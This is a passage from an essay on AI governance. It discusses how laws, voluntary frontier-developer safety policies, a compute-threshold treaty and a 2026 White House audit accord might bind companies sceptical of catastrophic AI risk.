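A law can bind a sceptical company without its consent. If the penalty for cheating is large enough, even firm B in the two-firm game will keep to a pact. The disagreement then moves to voters and legislators, whom companies can lobby. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that safety had made little headway with the US federal government, which was prioritising competitiveness and growth.

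*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says that the voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. According to Anthropic, governments have started to require frontier developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Karnofsky adds that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. A developer that is sceptical of the risk can therefore comply with most of these rules by writing and publishing a plan.

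Companies may also keep their legal duties separate from their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says its own practices sometimes go beyond the law, and it could drop those extra practices if its leaders became less worried.

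Lawmakers also have to choose a trigger. The European rules rely partly on the amount of computing power used to train a model, and so does the treaty that Scher and colleagues have drafted. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. People can measure computing power without agreeing on whether a model is dangerous, so it leaves less room for dispute than a test of weapons expertise. But the limit applies even if the model is harmless, so it burdens a sceptic almost as much as an unconditional pause. As training methods improve, developers can also build more capable models below the limit.

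The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and asks for outside audits rather than slower development, so even companies whose leaders oppose a slowdown could sign it. But if an auditor found something alarming, the company would still decide for itself whether to stop.

Still, the auditors could make a stronger agreement easier to write. Firms that want a contingent contract need someone to run the test and declare the result, and by 2027 every signatory should have an auditor who could at least begin that work. The firms would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, what each firm must do after one, and what penalty it faces if it refuses. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would set the required response for one kind of danger, and a law could set the penalty. A sceptic might accept that law more readily than a voluntary pause, because it would hold back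 her rivals for just as long.
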